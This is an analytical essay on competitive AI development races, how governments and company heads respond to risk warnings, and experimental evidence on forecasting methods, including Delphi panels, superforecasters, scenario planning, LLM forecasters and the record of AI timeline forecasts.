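When a leader wants to reach a powerful technology before a rival, her best choice depends on what the rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

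Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the rival. If $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by $\Delta$. It has to choose a level of safety $s$ that won't tempt the chasing team to overtake it. If the chasing team lets it win, the chasing team can expect a payoff of $s(1 - e)$. To win instead, the chasing team would have to reduce its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, and its expected payoff would then be just below $s - \Delta$ too. Overtaking is worthwhile if

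$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leading team therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1.

With a lead of $\Delta = 0.2$ and enmity of $e = 0.5$, the leading team chooses $s = 0.4$ and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose a safer $s = 0.6$, the chasing team would overtake, because it could expect almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from letting the leader win. If the teams were just as capable as before but minded losing more, with $e = 1$, the leading team could choose no more than $s = 0.2$ without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

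Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know different amounts. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, differences in skill matter more and cutting corners gains a team relatively little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
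|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. When $\mu = 2$, taking fewer precautions improves its chance of winning too little to justify the danger, so it chooses complete safety. Once teams can see their positions, they learn when the race is close, which is when cutting corners is worth the risk. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful, but here it would have been careful anyway. In the bottom row, a little knowledge can also be worse than a lot, because a weak team that can't see its rivals may take unnecessary risks.

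Extra competitors also make the race more dangerous. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team takes the whole prize, every precaution slows down the team that takes it, and no regulator or agreement can stop anyone from cutting corners. If being careful also made a system more useful, or if the runner-up could still run a profitable business, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker. Armstrong and colleagues point out that friendlier teams could agree to be safer than they would be when racing, but that secrecy might prevent the trust they would need. Hiding capabilities could therefore make an unregulated race safer but harder to end.

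The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how dangerous the technology is, so the only information that can do harm in it is information about rivals. Suppose instead that both teams think a disaster is half as likely as it really is, with $\Delta = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$ again. The chasing team is now so willing to take risks that it will overtake whenever it can, so the leading team has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the chasing team can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The teams think the chance of disaster is 40%, but it is really 80%. Correcting their mistake would lower the real chance to 60%.

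Warning a leader in a race about the danger can help, while news of a rival's progress makes things worse. But the same test result often contains both. If a government publishes evidence that a new AI model can break into well-defended computer networks, it tells everyone that such models are dangerous and that a particular company or country has one.

### An organisation that follows its routines

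So far this section has treated a government as a single person who wants something. Graham Allison, an American political scientist, called this the rational actor model in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, and compared it with two others. In his organisational model, a government's actions come mostly from large organisations following standard procedures. In his model of governmental politics, they result from bargaining between officials with different jobs and interests, and may be something that none of those officials wanted.

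In October 1962, American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba. On Allison's account, the plane did not fly for ten days, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over who should fly it. Soviet crews built missile sites without camouflage, as they did at home, even though their government wanted to keep the missiles secret. Historians have disputed some of Allison's details, but most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise how internal disputes and routines can get in the way of what leaders want.

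The prime minister's warning about the grid could easily fail in this way. Perhaps the energy department reviews its list of risks every spring, but the list has no entry for AI, and the cyber agency thinks the grid is the energy department's job. Nobody decides to ignore the 10%, but no procedure requires anyone to act on it. Nathan and Hyams cite similar work on climate policy by Rickards and colleagues, who found that even well-intentioned senior people can struggle to change much while keeping their positions.

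More information does little good here unless it triggers a procedure. A government could make a rule that if the testers' estimate goes above 4%, the energy minister has 30 days to fund the protection or publish her reasons for refusing. This would work fairly well even if the minister had no interest in AI. Its main weakness is that testers may feel some pressure to keep their estimate just under 4% if the department doesn't want to face the decision.

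If Allison's model of bargaining is closer to the truth, each department will use forecasts to support its own position. The energy department will quote the 10% when it asks for money, and the treasury will find another forecaster who says 2%. A third forecast might only prolong the argument. The two departments would do better to agree on a forecaster, and on what they would do at each estimate, before anyone knows the estimate.

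### Dror's case for better leaders

Yehezkel Dror's early proposals relied on politicians to use better analysis well. He was much less hopeful late in his career, when he wrote *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, an essay on subjects he developed fully in his 2014 book *Avant-Garde Politician*. One of the essay's nine propositions is that "enlightened voluntarism cannot be relied upon", meaning that people shouldn't count on scientists, companies and governments to restrain themselves from developing dangerous technologies.

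He reasoned that leaders who spend money on the future of humanity risk losing the next election. He expected some scientists and developers to ignore a code of ethics, whether by choice or under pressure from governments and markets. If most companies held back, he argued, others would make a lot of money by supplying what they wouldn't. He also thought cooperation between states would not survive a serious conflict of interests. He concluded that the world needs a strict global regime to control dangerous knowledge and tools, with limits on research and some intrusive surveillance.

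Dror thought only political leaders could create such a regime, and that nearly all of them lacked the moral and intellectual qualities to do it. His evidence in the essay is largely his impression from meeting senior politicians in many countries. He wanted to start by "priming" leaders, or telling them plainly what tasks they faced and the qualities they needed. He also suggested better advisers, university courses for future politicians, less influence of money in elections, and possibly more time between elections.

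The problem with this argument is that it again starts from enlightened voluntarism. Dror wrote that many leaders could improve if they were willing to, even at some risk to their careers. But a leader who would take that risk to become a better guardian of humanity already has most of the motivation he thought was missing.

Someone also has to choose the improved leaders. Voters may pick the candidate who promises relief over the one who promises flood defences. Letting experts decide who is qualified would give them the kind of power that Dror had earlier said scientists shouldn't have. He wanted leaders to have more power to overcome resistance, and he admitted that this would make bad leaders more dangerous. He thought new institutions could keep leaders in check, but he doesn't describe one in the essay. Some of his reforms would weaken the checks that already exist. Longer terms, for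 example, would reduce the pressure to campaign but would also keep bad leaders in office longer.

The modest part of his proposal, scientific briefings for ministers, is still worth doing because briefings are cheap and will help any minister who means well but doesn't know much. For the rest, it seems safer to rely on arrangements that work with leaders as they are, such as the independent audits Dror had proposed decades earlier.

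### The heads of AI companies

Company heads don't face voters, but investors can withhold money or replace them, and staff can leave or speak out. For example, 1,224 employees asked for tools to slow AI development. Many of these leaders also run companies whose stated mission is to benefit humanity.

Suppose a developer's testers discover, a week before a launch, that the new model can help an amateur attack the electricity grid. A public-spirited head of the company would delay the launch. She probably knows enough about her own model, since her company knows more about it than any government does. But she may know very little about her rivals' safeguards or how quickly grid operators could defend themselves, and good foresight would help her most with those questions.

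A head who wants to please investors would compare the lost sales with the cost of a scandal. The testers' report would change his mind only if the company would bear enough of the damage, and most of the cost of a blackout would fall on other people. Making the company legally liable for the damage might therefore influence him more than a better forecast would. A head racing competitors might delay the launch for a month if he was six months ahead, but not if he was two weeks ahead. In a company that follows routine, the launch would go ahead unless the safety framework gave somebody the authority to stop it.

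In the race model, a sincere mission can increase the pressure on a company to race. A team's enmity, $e$, measures how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own, whatever the reason. A leader who only wants to be rich may be content to own shares in the winner, but one who believes that her rivals would use AI to seize power, or would be careless with it, has a high $e$ for unselfish reasons. The chasing team in the example would cut its precautions just as far if its enmity came from such fears. More information about rivals could still help if it showed that they were more responsible than she feared.

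This also makes it difficult to infer company heads' motives from what they say. In 2026, several called for slower development. A head might do so out of fear, but a slowdown could also preserve the leading company's advantage or give a struggling one time to catch up. Sounding responsible helps with recruitment and may persuade a government to leave regulation to the industry. Some heads will have several of these motives and may not know which matters most.

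Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the head of an AI company puts public safety ahead of the company's interests. If 80% of safety-minded heads would call for a slowdown, but so would 60% of the others, her call for one should raise the observer's estimate only to 57%. If she instead gives outside inspectors the power to block her company's most profitable product, and 40% of safety-minded heads would do this but only 5% of the others, the estimate should rise to 89%. These numbers are made up, but actions that hurt the company's interests are generally better evidence than speeches because fewer people would take them for the wrong reasons. An observer still needs to check that the action really did hurt the company's interests, since a company that announces a delay for safety reasons may have had a product that wasn't ready.

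## Experiments and measured comparisons of foresight methods

Suppose the prime minister in the grid example wants to know whether the 10% figure is right before she spends £2 billion. She could ask a panel of experts, hire people with a good forecasting record, have officials work through scenarios, or ask an AI system. Researchers have tested all of these methods, usually by comparing the answers of people who used a method with those of people who didn't, or with their own earlier answers. The evidence is fairly good for forecasts of the next few months and very limited for anything decades away.

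### Asking experts in rounds

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, combines experts' estimates without letting them meet. An organiser sends every expert the same question and collects the answers privately. She then tells them the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asks them to estimate again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone outside the middle range to defend their answer or change it. The experts don't know who gave which estimate, so a senior or talkative expert can't dominate. The group's answer is the median of the final round, so the experts don't have to agree on it.

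heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early study in which RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody ever found out who was right.

Answers can converge like this without getting any better. Suppose five experts estimate that a blackout would last 2, 5, 10, 30 and 100 days. The organiser reports the median of 10, and the lowest expert then moves up to 6 and the highest comes down to 30. The longest estimate has gone from fifty times the shortest to six times, but the median is still 10 because the middle expert didn't move and nobody else crossed it.

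Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported experiments that checked whether the answers improve. The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated figures that they didn't know but the researchers could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Some of the experiments also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion:

| Comparison of group answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
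|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback, against first estimates (220 questions) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| 23 people after feedback, against their first estimates (20 questions) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same people after discussion in small groups, against their estimates after feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Groups of five using questionnaires, against groups of five using discussion (20 questions) | 13 | 0 | 7 |

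Feedback helped more often than it hurt, and the difference was statistically significant, but the improvement was small. Dalkey's explanation is that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate, and that the others brought the group's average closer to the truth by moving towards the middle.

The difference between 13 and 7 in the table favours questionnaires over discussion, but it isn't statistically significant. Dalkey concluded from these and other experiments that discussion usually makes estimates less accurate, which is a stronger claim than his own two tests support. He also found that asking people for their reasons and circulating them didn't improve accuracy, though many organisers regard this as the most valuable part of a Delphi.

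His most useful finding for readers of Delphi reports is probably that the more the students disagreed in the first round, the larger the group's error tended to be. Their disagreement was thus a rough guide to how far to trust the answer. After feedback, they agreed much more but were only slightly more accurate. A minister should therefore ask how far apart the experts were before they saw one another's answers.

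Later reviewers disagreed about the method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and thought it might be useful only as an informal exercise. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments was more favourable. Delphi groups were more accurate than the averaged judgments of people working alone in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with groups that simply talked, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and about the same in two. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, also found that Delphi led to better decisions than unconstrained discussion on a variety of tasks.

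A count of wins doesn't show how large they were, and many of these experiments used students. Delphi is probably a modest improvement on a meeting, provided the panel knows something about the question. But the choice of panel matters a lot, because different expert groups have reached different judgements, according to *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*. Dalkey found that larger groups gave more consistent answers, but he had drawn their members at random, and he doubted that anyone ever chooses a small advisory body that way. Organisers also use similar rounds to ask what policy should be, as Ojanen and colleagues did with their European experts. Those results are harder to judge because there is no correct answer to check them against.

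### Training, teams and top forecasters

The Good Judgment Project is the largest experiment on forecasting real events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it from 2011 to 2015 as an entry in a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as a country leaving the euro, and most questions resolved within a year. More than 2,000 people took part in the first year. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team.

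They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a single forecast, a simple version is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave the blackout a 30% chance would score 0.09 if it didn't happen and 0.49 if it did. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates, and watch for common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. This is impressive for an hour's work, but it changes any one forecast only slightly. If a forecaster says 80% about many events and 80% of them happen, her average score is 0.16. A 10% improvement would lower it to 0.144,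 which she could reach by saying 83% about events that happen 83% of the time.

Putting forecasters in teams helped more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Different conditions can explain the apparent conflict with Dalkey's results. His students answered in a closed session from what they already knew, while the project's teams worked online for months, could look things up, and received scores that showed them who tended to be right. Discussion is more useful when people have new information to share and a reason to care about accuracy.

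After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, about 60 people, into elite teams. According to Tetlock and Gardner, these forecasters became about 50% more accurate the next year, even though some must have been lucky in the first year and should have done worse. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also better than ordinary forecasters' forecasts 100 days ahead. The result shows that an organisation can find and keep good forecasters. It does not show how much of the gain came from grouping them, because the researchers chose them for their scores and not at random, and being in an elite team may have made them work harder.

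### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Scenario planning is harder to test because a scenario usually isn't a prediction, so researchers can't give it a Brier score. Experimenters have mostly measured how scenario planning changes people's judgement.

Experiments conflict on whether scenarios make forecasters more or less confident. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast to show how sure they were. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which is an improvement if they had been overconfident, as people often are. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the world's population up to five decades ahead, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in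 *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group and that his students knew more about their subject than Kuhn and Sniezek's did. Either difference could explain the conflict. A detailed story may also make a future easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely than it is.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students, that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. For example, people may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. This second finding is less convincing because, as Phadnis and colleagues note,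 the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have put effort into a method may well feel that they decided better.

Phadnis and colleagues tested people much closer to real decisions. They ran day-long workshops with American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their views would inform the actual plans. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts, within each type of organisation, to one of several scenarios. In the morning, the experts discussed their scenario, spread 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in it, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They answered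 the original questions again at midday, heard from the other groups in the afternoon, and answered the questions once more at the end.

In the first workshop, the experts changed 55% of their 343 judgements by the end of the day, either switching between yes and no or becoming more or less confident. They supported an investment in 80% of judgements beforehand and 73% afterwards. In the second workshop, they changed 69% of 285 judgements, but the scenarios barely changed their average confidence, which went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

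These percentages exaggerate the effect of the scenarios. There was no control group, and some people would have given different answers simply because the researchers asked them twice. The second workshop also used a seven-point confidence scale instead of a four-point one, which makes small changes more likely to show up.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Experts came to favour an investment more if it had looked useful in their scenario and less if it hadn't. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, a general tendency to change one's mind can't easily explain this. But the experts themselves had decided which investments looked useful, so to some extent they were agreeing with what they had said an hour or two earlier.

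Scenarios can influence experienced people, but a scenario's influence needn't depend on how likely it is. An official who reads only one vivid account of an AI disaster might move towards policies that would help in that disaster, even if they do harm in most other futures. Seeing several scenarios should reduce this problem. Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts preferred more flexible ways of investing after using several scenarios. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but it usually means giving something up, and "keeping options open" can also be an excuse for not deciding.

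### Firms that practise foresight

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum, 2018) compared how much foresight about 80 large, mostly European companies practised in 2008 with how much they needed, given how complex and changeable their businesses were. In 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown by 200% more.

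Foresight may not have caused these differences, because the companies chose their own practices. A well-run company is likely to have a decent foresight unit along with good managers, loyal customers and sensible finances, any of which could explain its profits. A company that was already doing well in 2008 would also have had more money to spend on foresight. Phadnis and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits.

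Seven years is long enough for some companies to go bankrupt or be taken over, so the companies that remain may not be typical. A few companies with very large gains in market value can also pull up the average for a whole group. Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight before performance, which is better than asking successful companies to remember how far-sighted they had been. Their evidence would be more convincing if something outside the companies' control, such as a new rule, had made some of them adopt foresight and not others.

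### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can make thousands of forecasts, but they are hard to test on past events, such as a 2022 election, because their training data may include the results. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by using events that hadn't happened yet. They asked which of 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast over three days in the autumn of 2025 and put them in a public archive before the results were known.

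About 20 AI models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons each. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, making a few each. Three investors who had finished or nearly finished MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology. The models and the people all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

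The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers as a group 0.19. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.001$), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain ($p = 0.063$). Three investors are also too few to represent their profession.

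Gemini was also the best of about 20 models on only 30 projects, so some of its lead was probably luck. On a second set of 26 projects, the models scored somewhat lower, though Gemini and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 were again among the strongest. The summaries may also have helped the models. GPT-5 wrote them, and they left out the pictures and public comments that a human investor would normally see.

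The managers did much better at identifying the five most successful projects, which raised nearly nine-tenths of all the money. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the best possible five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. Several AI models scored about as well as the managers. The people who rank middling projects most accurately may not be the best at predicting rare, very large outcomes, which matter most in catastrophic risk.

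It is less clear how people and AI systems should work together. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn that adding human judgement can make a good AI forecast worse. However, they identified the best model after seeing the results, whereas a government would have to choose one beforehand. They also didn't let people and models work on a forecast together. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites experiments in which human forecasters became 23% more accurate with a language model's help, but also other work that suggests more caution.

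Foresight professionals have a lower opinion of AI than these results might suggest. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) drew on a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work, and many worried that it makes things up and struggles to go beyond existing knowledge. The survey recorded their opinions and did not test the accuracy of the experts or the tools. The experts may also have been judging AI on a different task. Foresight work often requires thinking of possibilities nobody has listed, which the tournament didn't test because it involved ranking 30 projects from tidy summaries.

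### From a better forecast to a different decision

Most of the accurate forecasts in these experiments looked ahead by less than a year, and the Kickstarter campaigns closed within weeks. Some participants, such as those in the transport workshops, looked decades ahead, but nobody can score their forecasts until the 2040s. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Good short-range forecasters may still be better than other people at long-range questions, but they can't improve in the same way because they will wait decades for each score.

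Long-range warnings are also harder to score because people respond to them. The number of telephones in Africa in 1965 was the same whatever Dalkey's students guessed. But if the prime minister protects the grid because of a warning and no blackout follows, the forecasters may look wrong. Pérez-Ortiz points out that a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. For example, a confident prediction that a rival will soon build a dangerous AI system could persuade a company to build one first.

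Almost no one in these experiments was accountable for the decision. The students and volunteers risked only a poor score, and a manager who misjudged a Kickstarter project lost at most a small bonus. The transport experts came closest to having real authority, but they were advising the agencies, and Phadnis and colleagues measured the experts' opinions, not what the agencies later built.

A more accurate forecast may also leave the decision unchanged. If better forecasters move the prime minister's estimate from 10% to 7%, it is still above her break-even point of 4%. A foresight team's value therefore depends both on how good the team is and on how many of the government's decisions are close enough for a better estimate to change them.

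A government could test fairly cheaply whether trained forecasters change ministers' decisions. It could assign forecasters to a random half of its major spending reviews and compare what ministers decided in each half. It would know within a year or two whether the decisions differed, but it might take decades to learn whether the forecasters had improved them.

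## The record of forecasts about AI

Forecasters have only a short record of checkable predictions about AI. Most of these predictions were about how well AI systems would do on tests within one to three years. Governments more often want to know when AI will be able to do most human work, but nobody can yet score forecasts about that.

### Four sources of forecasts

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In their review, artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the review under the researchers' direction. The drafts included some invented citations and outdated facts, and the researchers checked every reference before publication. The published version still has at least one inconsistency,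 in the definition used for the best-known survey result.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Knowing the technology well hasn't made people good at predicting when it will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions about human-level AI and found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Their data were limited, but forecasters tended to say human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. The median answer in the 2023 survey, 24 years away, falls within that range.

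Tournaments and prediction markets reward people for being accurate. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users can revise their forecasts whenever they like. Their median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reported that it had already reached 2031 by the end of 2024, so it then rose by about two years. Metaculus has to define AGI as something a judge can verify, which is probably an easier target than the 2023 survey's and so gives an earlier date. Real-money markets are also less reliable on distant questions, because few people want to lock up their money for decades, and when little money is at stake, a rich investor in AI can move the price.

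Other forecasters build models based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, the most influential of these, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, and then when somebody could afford it. If that takes $R$ times as much computation as today's largest training run, and the largest run grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

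$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

Cotra's median date was around 2050, while later analyses using similar models and newer trends give dates around 2030. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computation AGI would require. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at fivefold growth, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the forecast by only about four years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year because nobody could pay for bigger runs, the same error would shift it by 17 years. These models also assume that enough computation will produce AGI, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

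The last method is to measure something, such as test scores or the length of the tasks AI can complete, and extend the trend. It needs the fewest assumptions, but it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Forecasts from all these sources have moved towards earlier dates in the past five years, and Sarma and colleagues treat this shift as one of the more robust signals available. The agreement between them is probably weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models.

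### What the question asks

The respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when AI would fully automate human labour. Their median was 2116, 69 years after their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Employers need time to adopt new technology, and people may resist it, but a 69-year delay is hard to believe, because employers would be paying people to do worse work at a higher cost. Many respondents probably had no settled view, and the wording of the questions helped shape their answers.

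The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the definition stays the same. A researcher can ask for the year by which the chance of an event reaches 50%, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Their review also describes high-level machine intelligence in two ways. The summary describes machines that outperform people at every task, while a later chapter describes machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. A minister who read only the later chapter would think the experts expected much slower progress than they did.

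The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, initially misdescribed a result from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and others. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that AI would end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and who expected a quarter of the panel to call that rapid, would answer 25% even if she gave the full rapid scenario almost no chance. The institute corrected its wording after a critic noticed, according to an exchange under its *Introducing LEAP*.

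The survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the experts' forecasts gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$) and a 60% chance by 2065 ($0.8 \times 0.75$), so the chance reaches 50% somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. This calculation is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but it puts the experts'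 date several years later than the headline figure of 2050.

Experts can disagree widely even when a question is precise. The panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### A test of experts and superforecasters

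In 2022 the institute brought 169 experts and superforecasters together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened:

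| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On the Brier scale, the superforecasters scored

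$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95$$

and the experts

$$(0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84.$$

Lower scores are better, and the worst possible is 1.

These scores are very poor, but one question can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities don't match how often things happen. If she gives each of 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance, one should happen on average, and she will look hopeless to anyone who sees only that one. The gold medal is better evidence of which group was closer to the truth than of either group's calibration. The experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an observer who began undecided between the two forecasts should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1.

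If the four outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models probably lies behind all four, so both groups may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. The comparison also leaves out the rest of the tournament. Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. They also didn't underestimate every technology, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

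Participants' individual forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Both methods suit slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which many of the questions concerned. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A government that commissions an expensive panel should at least compare the panel's forecast with the current trend.

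### What forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would do by the end of it. Most had some experience of AI and half expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030, so they were hardly a typical group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

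| Measure | Latest value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
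| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. The two capability forecasts with the largest errors were too low, by 20 percentage points for cybersecurity and nearly 13 for computer tasks. The forecast for software was about 7 points too high.

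Forecasters did worse on social effects. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the same growth from that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the old figure explains perhaps 40% of the error. They also overestimated the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem, by a factor of more than three. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI can't explain both errors. A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and still not know what customers will pay for it or whether voters will care.

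The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people with little training. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework during the year, so forecasts about that category could not be scored.

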